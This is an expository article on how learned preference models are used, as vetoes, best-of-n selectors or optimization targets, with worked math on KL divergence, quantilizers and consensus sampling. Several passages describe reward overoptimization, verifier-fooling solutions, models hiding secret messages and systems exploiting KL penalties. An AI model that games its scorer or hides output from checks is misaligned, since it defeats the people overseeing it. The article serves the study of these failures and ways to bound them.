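# Learned preference models as vetoes rather than optimization targets

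## Preference models and the ways they are used

A preference model predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. Developers train it on human judgements and then use it to score the outputs of another model, usually a language model. Most papers call it a reward model, since its best-known use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Every preference model makes mistakes, because it learns from a limited number of judgements by people who disagree with one another and sometimes judge badly. Developers therefore have to choose which decisions to base on its scores.

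Engineers can use a preference model narrowly, as a veto that rejects or flags every output scoring below a fixed threshold and leaves the rest as they are. They can also make the score a target, training or searching the whole system to push the score as high as possible. Best-of-n selection, in which the system draws n candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score, is somewhere between the two. Engineers often call it a filter, which is misleading because best-of-n maximizes the score over a small set of candidates, which a filter does not do.

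The generator is the model that produces the candidate outputs (papers call it the policy while it is in training). The reference distribution is how likely the generator is to produce each output before any filtering, selection or further training.

### From comparisons to scores

People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, illustrate this with a question about who the president of South Africa is. One language model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The person judging preferred the second answer. The resulting label records only that choice, not whether correctness, length or caution decided it.

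*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an influential version of the procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose work included ranking four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the dataset's roughly 33,000 prompts produced far more than 33,000 comparisons. For the preference model, the researchers took a language model with six billion parameters, removed its final layer and trained it to output a single number when given a prompt and an answer.

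To turn comparisons into numbers, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The difference between A's score and B's score is the log odds that a person picks A over B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of three points would give 0.95.

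Training starts with meaningless scores and corrects them pair by pair. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on score differences.

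Errors come from both the labels and the formula. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the model learns from many comparisons on which labelers disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labelers may also be systematically biased, preferring a longer response because it looks more helpful or rewarding confidence in a wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including that preferences are transitive, that one number can capture them, and that it makes no difference which annotator is judging. Real preferences often break these assumptions.

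The learned function can also be erratic where it has little information. In early 2024, the Interconnects newsletter post *Why reward models are key for alignment* fed a publicly available preference model one sentence a word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. Fragments are an unfair test for a model meant to judge complete answers, and newer models may well behave better. Still, a generator under training can produce similarly unusual text, and the training algorithm treats a high score there the same as a high score anywhere else.

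### A ranking without a zero

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example, making them 102 and 101, leaves the probability at 0.73 and the loss unchanged. The added number can differ from prompt to prompt, since labelers only compare answers to the same prompt.

Comparisons rank answers but don't establish whether any of them is acceptable. For example, one prompt might have two good answers, one slightly better, and another might have two dangerous answers, one slightly less dangerous. If people prefer the better answer in each pair 73% of the time, scores of 2 and 1 fit both pairs perfectly.

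How much a constant added to every score for a prompt matters depends on how the preference model is used. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two scoring functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and lead reinforcement learning to the same optimal generator, under the usual objective that rewards high scores and penalizes distance from the reference distribution. The optimal generator multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential function of its score, then rescales so that the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Adding a constant to every score multiplies everything by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The constant doesn't affect best-of-n either, because the same answer still has the highest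 score.

Pairwise training determines the differences between scores, which are all an optimization target needs, but not their absolute level. A veto with a fixed threshold depends on that level, even though it looks like the more modest use. Adding 100 to every score, for example, could make every output pass.

Developers set a zero for the scores mostly by convention. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, centred theirs on the average output of the generator before optimization. Each convention shifts all scores by a single amount, so neither determines the separate constant for each prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, reports that an off-the-shelf preference model gave high positive scores to both answers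 in each pair from a public set of human comparisons. A veto with its threshold at zero would have let through the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones.

One remedy is to let labelers reject every answer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds a "reject all" option to the list of answers and defines its score as zero. An answer's score then equals the log odds that a person picks it over rejecting everything. If 60% of people would choose an answer and 20% would reject them all, the score is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. A positive score means the answer is acceptable by the standards of that prompt. Those standards vary because people tolerate small flaws in a story that they would not tolerate in a factual answer. The method inherits the labelers' errors, as any other would, but it has them judge whether answers are acceptable, which is the judgment a veto requires.

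Another remedy is to train on individual labels instead of comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes outcome reward models, which are trained on solutions individually labelled correct or incorrect and so output a probability of correctness. This works well where correctness is clearly defined, as in mathematics. For an ordinary preference model, developers can also choose a usable threshold after training by checking scores against a labelled sample.

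### Four uses in order of selection strength

Elsewhere in the same textbook, Lambert gives an example in which a generator produces four answers to one prompt and the preference model scores them 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. These scores can affect the result to quite different degrees, depending on how they are used.

The mildest use is flagging. With a threshold of 0.35, the system marks the second answer for human review. Users still see the same outputs unless someone acts on the flag.

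Rejecting answers below the threshold removes the second answer and leaves the other three with the same odds relative to one another as before. The veto treats an answer scored 0.4 the same as one scored 0.9. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) formalizes this for a safety filter, which either passes an output or replaces it with a rejection, depending only on which side of the threshold its score lies. (In that paper a high score means danger, so the filter blocks outputs above the threshold.) Such a filter can err by passing a bad output, called a false accept, or by blocking a good one, called a false reject. The acceptance rate is the share of all the generator's outputs, good and bad, that pass.

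With best-of-4, the system returns the answer that scored 0.9 and discards the other three, including two that passed the veto. The score an answer needs is no longer fixed but depends on the other candidates, and it tends to rise as n grows. Best-of-n also always returns an answer, so if all four candidates are terrible, the user gets the least terrible one. This failure prompted Rho and Lee to add their outside option.

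The terminology hides the difference between using a preference model as a filter and using it as a target. Gao and colleagues note that best-of-n is also called rejection sampling or reranking. In computational statistics, where rejection sampling began, the method is a true filter that draws samples from an easy distribution and discards those that are not permissible. Lambert writes of the language-model version that "the filter is a reward model", but that procedure ranks the candidates and keeps the top ones for further training. The Interconnects post uses "filter" even more loosely, for the preference model in reinforcement learning, where the score is plainly a target.

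The strongest use is training the generator to score highly. Developers change the generator's parameters so that its future answers score higher, rather than choosing among four finished answers. They then sample from the changed generator and repeat. This process can make an answer that scores 0.9 or well above it common, even if the original generator would almost never have given that answer.

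This ordering holds in typical settings, but not always. A veto that passes only one output in a thousand is more selective than best-of-4. The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* also describes hybrids in which a preference model filters or re-weights training data, so that a selection made once ends up in the generator's parameters. In that setting, the choice of which scores to compare also matters. Lambert's full example has five prompts with four answers each, and he contrasts keeping the best answer to each prompt with keeping the five best answers overall. Under the second rule, the third prompt contributes two answers and the fifth contributes none. Scores from pairwise training support the first rule better, because comparing answers across prompts relies on per-prompt constants that pairwise comparisons leave undetermined.

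### Measuring how far the outputs move

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection or training moves the output distribution from the reference distribution. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible outputs, where p is an output's probability after selection or training and q is its probability under the reference distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

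Suppose a generator gives only short answers, with probability 0.9, and long answers, with probability 0.1, and that training it against a preference model that scores longer answers higher reverses these probabilities. The short answers contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or −0.22, to the KL divergence from the original generator, and the long answers contribute 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.98, for a total of about 1.76 nats. If training had shifted the proportions only to 80% short and 20% long, the divergence would be about 0.04 nats. The divergence is zero if the generator doesn't change, and infinite if the new generator can produce something that the original never could.

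The calculation would give the same result whether the long answers were more thorough or merely padded, because KL divergence measures the size of a change, not its merit. Gao and colleagues caution that some changes increase KL without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. Wahi (2026) makes a related point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*: a method can move far in a direction where the score stays accurate, or move very little and reach an error close to the starting point.

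### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Concern about using measures as targets predates language models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, which is later and broader, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

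For preference models, the corresponding failure is overoptimization, which means raising the model's score past the point where true quality levels off or starts to fall. Some authors count only the cases where quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word only when a higher score strictly lowers true quality, and Wahi looks for a step at which the score goes up while an independent assessment goes down.

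The damage from maximizing a preference model's score comes from errors that differ between answers, because a search for the highest score favours answers whose quality the model overestimates. Inaccuracy alone does not cause this damage. In Wahi's example, the score exceeds true quality by the same constant for every answer, so it ranks the answers perfectly and maximizing it still selects the best one.

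Suppose a generator usually gives answers with a true quality of 5, which the preference model scores correctly. One time in a hundred, it gives a flashy answer with a true quality of 3, which the model scores at 6. A veto with a threshold of 4 wrongly accepts the flashy answer, but the generator still gives it only one time in a hundred. Training the generator to maximize the same score pushes it towards giving the flashy answer every time, so the same scoring error can affect up to a hundred times as many answers.

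A model's accuracy in one role is therefore weak evidence that it will work well in another. *RePro* (2025), which trains a language model to rephrase web text for reuse as training data, reports that a metric useful for selecting data may be a poor reward to optimize. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that the most accurate judge of fixed answers need not be the best training signal. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), detectors for known exploits cancel any positive preference score an offending image has earned, but an image that avoids the exploits gets no bonus. The developers chose this design so that the detectors would not become new optimization targets.

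## What a veto does to a model's outputs

### Conditioning on acceptance

Let p(y) be the probability of output y under the reference distribution, and let a be the veto's acceptance rate. When the veto blocks an output, the system can refuse to answer or sample again until an output passes.

If the system refuses when an output is vetoed, every output that passes keeps its original probability. Refusals take up the remaining 1 − a, where a is the total probability of the outputs that pass.

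If the system draws again, the outputs that pass share out the blocked probability. An output can appear on the first draw, with probability p(y). It can also appear on the second, after one blocked draw, with probability (1 − a) × p(y), or on the third, with probability (1 − a)² × p(y), and so on. These terms add up to p(y)/a, so the distribution after the veto, v, is

v(y) = p(y)/a if y passes, and v(y) = 0 if it does not.

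A veto applies what statisticians call conditioning to a model's outputs. If a is the probability that an output passes, every output that passes becomes 1/a times as likely. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of all the outputs that pass. The system needs 1/a draws on average to produce one of these outputs, so a stricter veto takes longer.

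The KL divergence from the reference distribution is the average of ln(v(y)/p(y)) over the outputs that the system now gives. The ratio v(y)/p(y) is 1/a for all of them, so the divergence is −ln a. A veto that passes 90% of outputs gives a divergence of about 0.1 nats, and one that passes one output in a thousand gives 6.9 nats.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that, of all the distributions that never give a blocked output, the vetoed distribution v diverges least from the generator's distribution p. For any such distribution r, the divergence from p equals the divergence from v plus the constant −ln a. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is at r = v.

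Their experiments give an idea of how much output a strict veto discards. They had Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, write 30-token texts, and accepted only those containing the word "amazing". About one in 435 passed, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.1 nats from the model's original distribution. They then trained a second generator to approximate the filtered distribution and applied the same veto to its outputs. This raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416 with little distortion of the filtered distribution. Prompting the model to use the word also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became less varied and the word tended to appear near the beginning.

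Training did not make the veto unnecessary, because ordinary fine-tuning never reduces an output's probability to zero. Kim and colleagues also prove, assuming P ≠ NP, that for some generators and vetoes, no efficient model that writes one token at a time can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly.

### Disguised errors in a worked example

Consider a generator whose answers are 90% good, 9.9% plainly bad and 0.1% disguised. The disguised answers are bad ones that the preference model scores above everything else. A veto passes 98% of the good answers, 5% of the plainly bad ones and all the disguised ones. Its acceptance rate is

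a = (0.90 × 0.98) + (0.099 × 0.05) + (0.001 × 1) ≈ 0.888.

Dividing each term by a gives the new shares. Good answers rise to 99.3% and plainly bad ones fall from 9.9% to about 0.56%. Disguised answers rise only from 0.1% to about 0.11%, because 1/a is about 1.13.

Best-of-n returns a disguised answer whenever at least one of the n candidates is disguised, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. Unrestrained maximization always returns a disguised answer because it finds the highest score.

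| Use of the score | Disguised share of outputs |
|---|---|
| No selection | 0.1% |
| Veto with a ≈ 0.888 | 0.11% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% |
| Unrestrained maximization | 100% |

The preference model is the same in every row and makes the same mistakes, which the veto does not correct. A service that gives a million answers a day would send out about 1,000 disguised answers without the veto and about 1,126 with it. The veto also doesn't select among the good answers, whereas best-of-n would tend to pick the better ones.

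The example also somewhat favors the veto because it puts the disguised answers at the top of the scale. If they had scored just above the threshold, the veto would still have passed them, but best-of-16 would usually have picked a good answer with a higher score.

KL divergence does not capture the difference between using a preference model as a veto and using it as an optimization target. This veto moves the distribution by about 0.12 nats. A training algorithm that moved it by the same amount could concentrate the whole change on disguised answers, raising their share to about 4.3%, more than forty times its starting value. The veto instead makes every output that passes more likely by the same factor. Its safety comes from the limit on how much more likely any single output can become, which is a stronger condition than a small divergence.

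The veto in the example blocks about 11.2% of all outputs, and roughly one in six of those is good. This loss may be more serious than the formula suggests, because the good answers that a veto blocks may have something in common. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that methods for reducing toxic output, including filtering the training data, also reduced a model's coverage of text about marginalized groups and of their dialects. Human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong filtering. A veto can remove most of what a model would have written about some subject, even though it preserves the relative odds of any two outputs that pass.

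How strict to be depends on what each kind of error costs. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works through the standard rule for a classifier that gives calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the answers to which it gives a 5% chance of being bad, about 5% are. The system should block an answer when that probability is at least

cost of a false reject / (cost of a false reject + cost of a false accept).

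If passing a bad answer is 19 times as bad as blocking a good one, the threshold for blocking is a 5% chance that the answer is bad. Developers can move this threshold when their priorities change, without retraining the classifier. Gans argues more generally for training on accuracy and applying preferences afterwards, because training with unequal penalties for errors can blur distinctions that no later threshold can recover. This result depends on how the penalties affect learning, and it can reverse when people find it hard to turn probabilities into decisions.

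### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a closely related design in 2015 called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in some base distribution by their estimated value and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it picks a random action from the best 1%, measured by probability under the base distribution rather than by number of actions. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, suggests that the base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.

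Mathematically, a quantilizer is a veto with a = q, but its acceptance rate is fixed and its threshold varies by prompt, whereas a veto has a fixed threshold and a varying acceptance rate. A quantilizer therefore needs only a ranking, which pairwise training supplies. Like best-of-n, though, it always returns something, however bad the options are.

Taylor's main result bounds the harm that the estimate of value leaves out. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be this hidden harm for action y, and let C be its average under the base distribution, the sum of p(y) × c(y). The quantilizer gives each action y a probability of at most p(y)/q, so its expected hidden harm is at most the sum of (p(y)/q) × c(y), which is C/q. This bound is 10 times the base distribution's expected hidden harm when q = 10%, and 100 times when q = 1%.

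The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so it holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or can recognize it. The same argument covers any veto, with a in place of q.

In the worked example, 0.1% of all answers are disguised, and all of them rank in the top 1%. A quantilizer with q = 1% therefore gives a disguised answer 10% of the time. That is the full hundredfold increase the bound allows, and slightly more than best-of-100 produces. Such a bound is reassuring only when q is fairly large or the base distribution is very safe.

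Taylor also showed that, for a given cost bound, no other rule does better on estimated value. Suppose a rule makes one action more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. If the hidden cost falls on that action alone, the expected cost rises by a factor of more than 1/q. A rule that keeps the bound for every possible cost must therefore give each action y a probability of at most p(y)/q, where p(y) is its original probability. A quantilizer maximizes estimated value within that limit by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability until the total reaches one.

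*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, states the bound in terms of the score's errors. If the score overestimates true value by c on average under a trusted distribution, then it overestimates the top-scoring fraction f of outputs by at most c/f on average. The flashy answer from the earlier example, which is overrated by 3 points and given one time in a hundred, reaches this limit. The average overestimate across all answers is 0.03 points, so the limit for the top 1% is 0.03/0.01, or 3 points.

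### What the bound assumes

The first assumption is that the reference distribution is tolerable. The bound limits how much worse the outputs can be than the reference distribution, so it gives little protection if the generator is already dangerous. Suppose that on some unusual prompt the generator's answers are 99% plainly bad, 0.9% good and 0.1% disguised, and that the veto makes errors at the same rates as before. Only 5.9% of the answers pass, and 83% of those are plainly bad. A system that kept drawing until something passed would give a bad answer about 85% of the time. A system that refused after a single blocked draw would give a bad answer about 5% of the time and refuse in most other cases. An acceptance rate of 0.888 averaged over all prompts would not reveal this problem, because the bound for each prompt depends on that prompt's own acceptance rate.

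Welbl and colleagues' toxicity filter illustrates how a veto's effect depends on the prompt. The filter drew up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a classifier scored below a threshold. It reduced how often a separate classifier rated at least one of 25 outputs toxic, from 44% to 5% for harmless prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic prompts. If all four draws failed, the system returned the least toxic one instead of refusing, which probably accounts for some of the remaining toxicity.

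The harms also have to be tolerable on their own, without benefits offsetting them. If one action in a hundred in the base distribution does 100 units of hidden harm and another does 100 units of hidden good, the average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 1% could select only the harmful action. MIRI lists this among the design's weaknesses, since quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

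*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee holds. If the unmeasured part of performance has an upper bound but no lower bound, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If it has a lower bound but no upper bound, either full optimization or imitation gives a better one. If it has neither bound, only imitation guarantees anything. A veto that accepts most outputs comes close to imitation, but it still has no guarantee in that last case.

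The threshold must also stay fixed. Raising it improves average scores but lowers a and loosens the bound. *Embedded Agency* describes the quantilizer's risk level as a knob that "will seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure". In the worked example, a quantilizer gives disguised answers 1% of the time at q = 10%, 10% of the time at q = 1%, and 100% of the time at q = 0.1%. How quickly very strict thresholds fail in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the preference model's errors are.

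Finally, the generator must not adapt to the veto. The formula multiplies p(y), the probability that the generator produces the output before the veto is applied, and training against the veto would change p. If disguised answers grew from 0.1% to 10% of the generator's output, the bound would still be correct but would allow a share of about 11%. In tasks with many steps, small increases can build up even if the generator never changes.

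### Where a safe base might come from

Critics of quantilizers object that a suitable base distribution may not exist. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. It adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its restraint when it improves itself or builds a successor. Taylor considers a related worry, that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and replies that it would avoid doing so if such delegation were bizarre under the base distribution. This reply also depends on having a good base distribution.

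Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but developers can only approximate it by training a model to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this weakens the protection in unfamiliar situations. An ideal imitator that has never seen what people do in a situation cannot rule much out, so it gives some probability to actions that no person it learned from would take. It gives simple strategies more probability than complicated ones, and "from now on, get as much reward as possible" is fairly simple. Cohen and colleagues prove that after an unprecedented event a reward-seeking system can switch to a nearly optimal strategy with only a small increase in KL divergence. Their bound on that increase depends on how simple the event and the goal are, and more training data improves the protection extremely slowly.

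They tested part of this by fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty that kept it close to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained system exploited the fact that Mixtral rarely rules out simple behaviour, a result they describe as "not catastrophic, but it is bad".

The argument seems more worrying for training with a KL penalty than for a mild veto. If the imitator gives some disastrous behaviour a one-in-a-million chance, a veto with a = 0.888 leaves it at 1.13 in a million. A maximizer allowed a KL divergence of 13.8 nats could make the same behaviour certain. A quantilizer falls between them, depending on q. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which in theory avoids the problem, but the ideal version is intractable and they had no way to test the proposal.

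A base distribution might also be safe but too weak to be useful. If only one in a million of its samples solves a problem, a quantilizer needs a q of around one in a million to solve it reliably, and the bound then allows hidden harm to grow a millionfold. Training a better generator, as Kim and colleagues did, avoids most of the wasted draws but doesn't remove this risk, because their second generator approximates the filtered distribution, in which acceptable outputs are 435 times as likely as in the original.

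Carey's experiments suggest that restrained selection beats maximization more reliably than it beats plain imitation. They used three simulated games in which the score was a poor measure of success. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the system trained to maximize this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers, which Carey built by imitating only the best-scoring human demonstrations, outperformed the maximizers in all three games. They clearly beat a model that imitated every demonstration only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two. The bound does not strictly apply to these quantilizers because they were learned approximations, a problem that a veto avoids by filtering actual samples.

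Theory supports the idea that some restraint leaves room for improvement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable maximizer of an imperfect objective brings about catastrophe, unless the objective carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that for any amount of information, however small, there is an objective carrying that much with which a sufficiently limited agent does better than the status quo. The proof doesn't show how developers would find that objective or the right limit. The *Quantilization* reference page on the forum LessWrong, where Taylor presented some of this work, likewise describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

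Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid having to identify one trusted model. They start with k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it, then looks up the probability that every model gives to that output. It accepts the output with probability

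average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all k probabilities.

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

With three models and s = 2, an output always passes if all three give it the same probability. An output passes about 14% of the time if two of the models give it probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 and the third gives it 0.5. An output that only one of the models would ever produce never passes.

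In any one round, the chance of drawing and accepting a given output equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average over any s safe models. Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. With R = 10 and an average risk of one in a million, that risk is at most one in 100,000.

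Unlike an ordinary veto, this rule can stop disguised answers. Kalai and colleagues aim it at harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an image. A model that hides such a message assigns the image a much higher probability than the other models do, and the rule uses this difference. The rule works less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

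The method needs several safe models whose likely outputs overlap. Independently trained language models may overlap very little even when all of them are harmless, in which case the algorithm mostly abstains. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), records acceptance probabilities after failed draws and uses them to exclude models that look unsafe for a particular task. It proves that the risk stays below a threshold the operator can control.

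## Picking the best of n candidates

In best-of-n, the system draws n candidates independently for the same prompt, scores each one and returns the candidate with the highest score. Developers don't have to train the generator or choose a threshold, and the n draws can run at the same time. Each answer that a user sees requires n generations and n scorings.

### A cap that grows with n

Best-of-n can return an output y only if y is among the candidates. Each candidate is y with probability p(y) under the reference distribution, so the chance that at least one is y is at most n × p(y). Best-of-n therefore makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. Taylor's bound applies here as it does to a veto, so expected hidden harm can rise at most n-fold.

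Most outputs gain far less than a factor of n. Suppose an output scores higher than a fraction u of the reference distribution, and ties are negligible. It is selected only if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which happens with probability u^(n−1), so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). With n = 16, the top-scoring output becomes almost 16 times as likely, an output at the 83rd percentile keeps roughly its original probability, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

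The KL divergence from the reference distribution is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns. The average of ln u over those outputs is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula in a footnote, and many later papers treat it as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is loose when a generator gives a few answers with high probability. For example, a generator that always gives the same answer has a divergence of zero for any n, but the formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16.

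| n | Largest possible gain in probability | KL divergence (nats) | Answers from the top 1% by score | Answers from the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4-fold | 0.64 | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 16-fold | 1.84 | 14.9% | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 1,000-fold | 5.91 | over 99.99% | practically none |
| 60,000 | 60,000-fold | 10.0 | practically all | practically none |

KL divergence grows slowly with n, so it can make a large n look milder than it is. Going from 16 candidates to 60,000 multiplies the divergence by about five and the cap by 3,750.

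### Why small n resembles a veto and large n a target

At small n, best-of-n mostly removes low-scoring answers. Picking the best of four candidates cuts the share of answers from the bottom half from 50% to about 6%, and picking from sixteen nearly eliminates them. The preference model only has to tell poor answers from decent ones, as it does when used as a veto. Its errors at the very top of the scale matter little because so few candidates rarely include an answer that scores that high.

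Once n is large enough to eliminate the low-scoring answers, increasing it further only selects more finely among high-scoring ones. With 1,000 candidates, the selected answer almost always scores in the top 1%, and the result depends on how the preference model ranks outputs that it probably saw rarely or never in training. That is why disguised answers, which were rarely selected at n = 16 in the earlier three-class example, were the majority of those selected at n = 1,000.

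The possible benefit of adding candidates also shrinks as n grows. Even if the preference model ranked every answer perfectly, best-of-n would beat a single draw with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. Going from 16 to 1,000 can add at most six percentage points to this win rate, although those points may be the ones that matter on tasks where good answers are very rare.

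Best-of-n also scores slightly lower than its cap allows. A veto that passes only the top sixteenth of outputs has the same 16-fold cap as best-of-16 and also needs 16 draws on average, but its outputs score at the 96.9th percentile on average, compared with the 94.1st for best-of-16. This agrees with Taylor's result that a quantilizer gets the most estimated value from a given cap. However, best-of-16 has a smaller KL divergence and finishes after exactly 16 draws.

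### Early results

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, used best-of-n to compare ways of scoring summaries of Reddit posts. They drew up to 2,048 summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and picked the best according to either one of three preference models or ROUGE, a standard metric that counts overlaps with a human-written summary. People then judged the selected summaries. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the preference models, and at a substantially lower level. Best-of-n suits this comparison because it depends only on how each score ranks the summaries, so the scores can be on different scales.

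A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied the method in *WebGPT* to a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote answers with references. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on the model's size. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. If people had agreed perfectly with the preference model, the figure would have been about 98%. Disagreement among the labelers explains part of that gap, and errors in the preference model presumably explain much of the rest.

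Reinforcement learning against the same preference model did less well. People preferred its answers to the original model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 benefits from hindsight, since the system can visit many more websites before it chooses an answer. But it requires 64 browsing sessions per question, each with up to 100 actions. They found that some sampling was generally an efficient use of computing power, "but not too much", because beyond a point it was better to use the same computing power on a larger model.

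Combining the two methods improved little on best-of-n alone. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes a generator's answers less varied, so extra draws add less. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on programming problems in *The Best of N Worlds*. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the share that it solved at least once in 128 attempts from 54.1% to 51.6%. They propose training for the best score among k attempts instead, which raised that score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

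The clearest early case of overoptimization came from mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier to predict that label. Using the verifier to choose among sampled solutions let a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a fine-tuned model about 30 times its size that answered once.

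Accuracy rose until the system was choosing from about 400 solutions, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Because they checked final answers against known ones, the fall was a real loss of accuracy rather than a disagreement between two preference models. They used 100 solutions in most experiments, which gave most of the gain with about a quarter of the computation.

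Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer also improved results. With 100 solutions, the best number of voters was three to five, and with 3,200 it was about 30, or roughly the top 1%. The verifier's scores determine which solutions can vote, and agreement among those solutions determines the answer. A wrong solution with a very high score therefore affects the final answer only if enough other voting solutions reach the same wrong answer.

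### Why a larger n can make answers worse

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how much an imperfect preference model limits any method that draws candidates and scores them. The paper measures the preference model's inaccuracy by ε², the average squared difference between its score and true quality over answers drawn from the reference distribution. An error on a common answer therefore raises ε² much more than an equal error on a rare one.

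They compare each method with a better distribution of answers that it is meant to match. The method's regret is how far its average true quality falls short of that distribution's. Regret depends partly on coverage, which reflects how readily the generator already gives the better answers. The coverage coefficient C (not the C in Taylor's bound) is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better distribution to its reference probability, averaged over the better distribution. A higher C means worse coverage. If a generator is right one time in 20, and the better distribution contains only its right answers in their original proportions, C is 20.

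Huang and colleagues prove that whatever method a developer uses, there are cases in which its regret is at least

¼ × √(C × ε²).

With C = 20 and ε² = 0.0001, this limit is about 0.011 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. More computing power doesn't lower it, because it comes from what the preference model doesn't capture about true quality.

An upper bound on regret for best-of-n has two main terms. One is roughly C/n and shrinks as n grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. If one answer in 20 is right, a set of four contains a right answer 19% of the time, and a set of 64 contains one 96% of the time.

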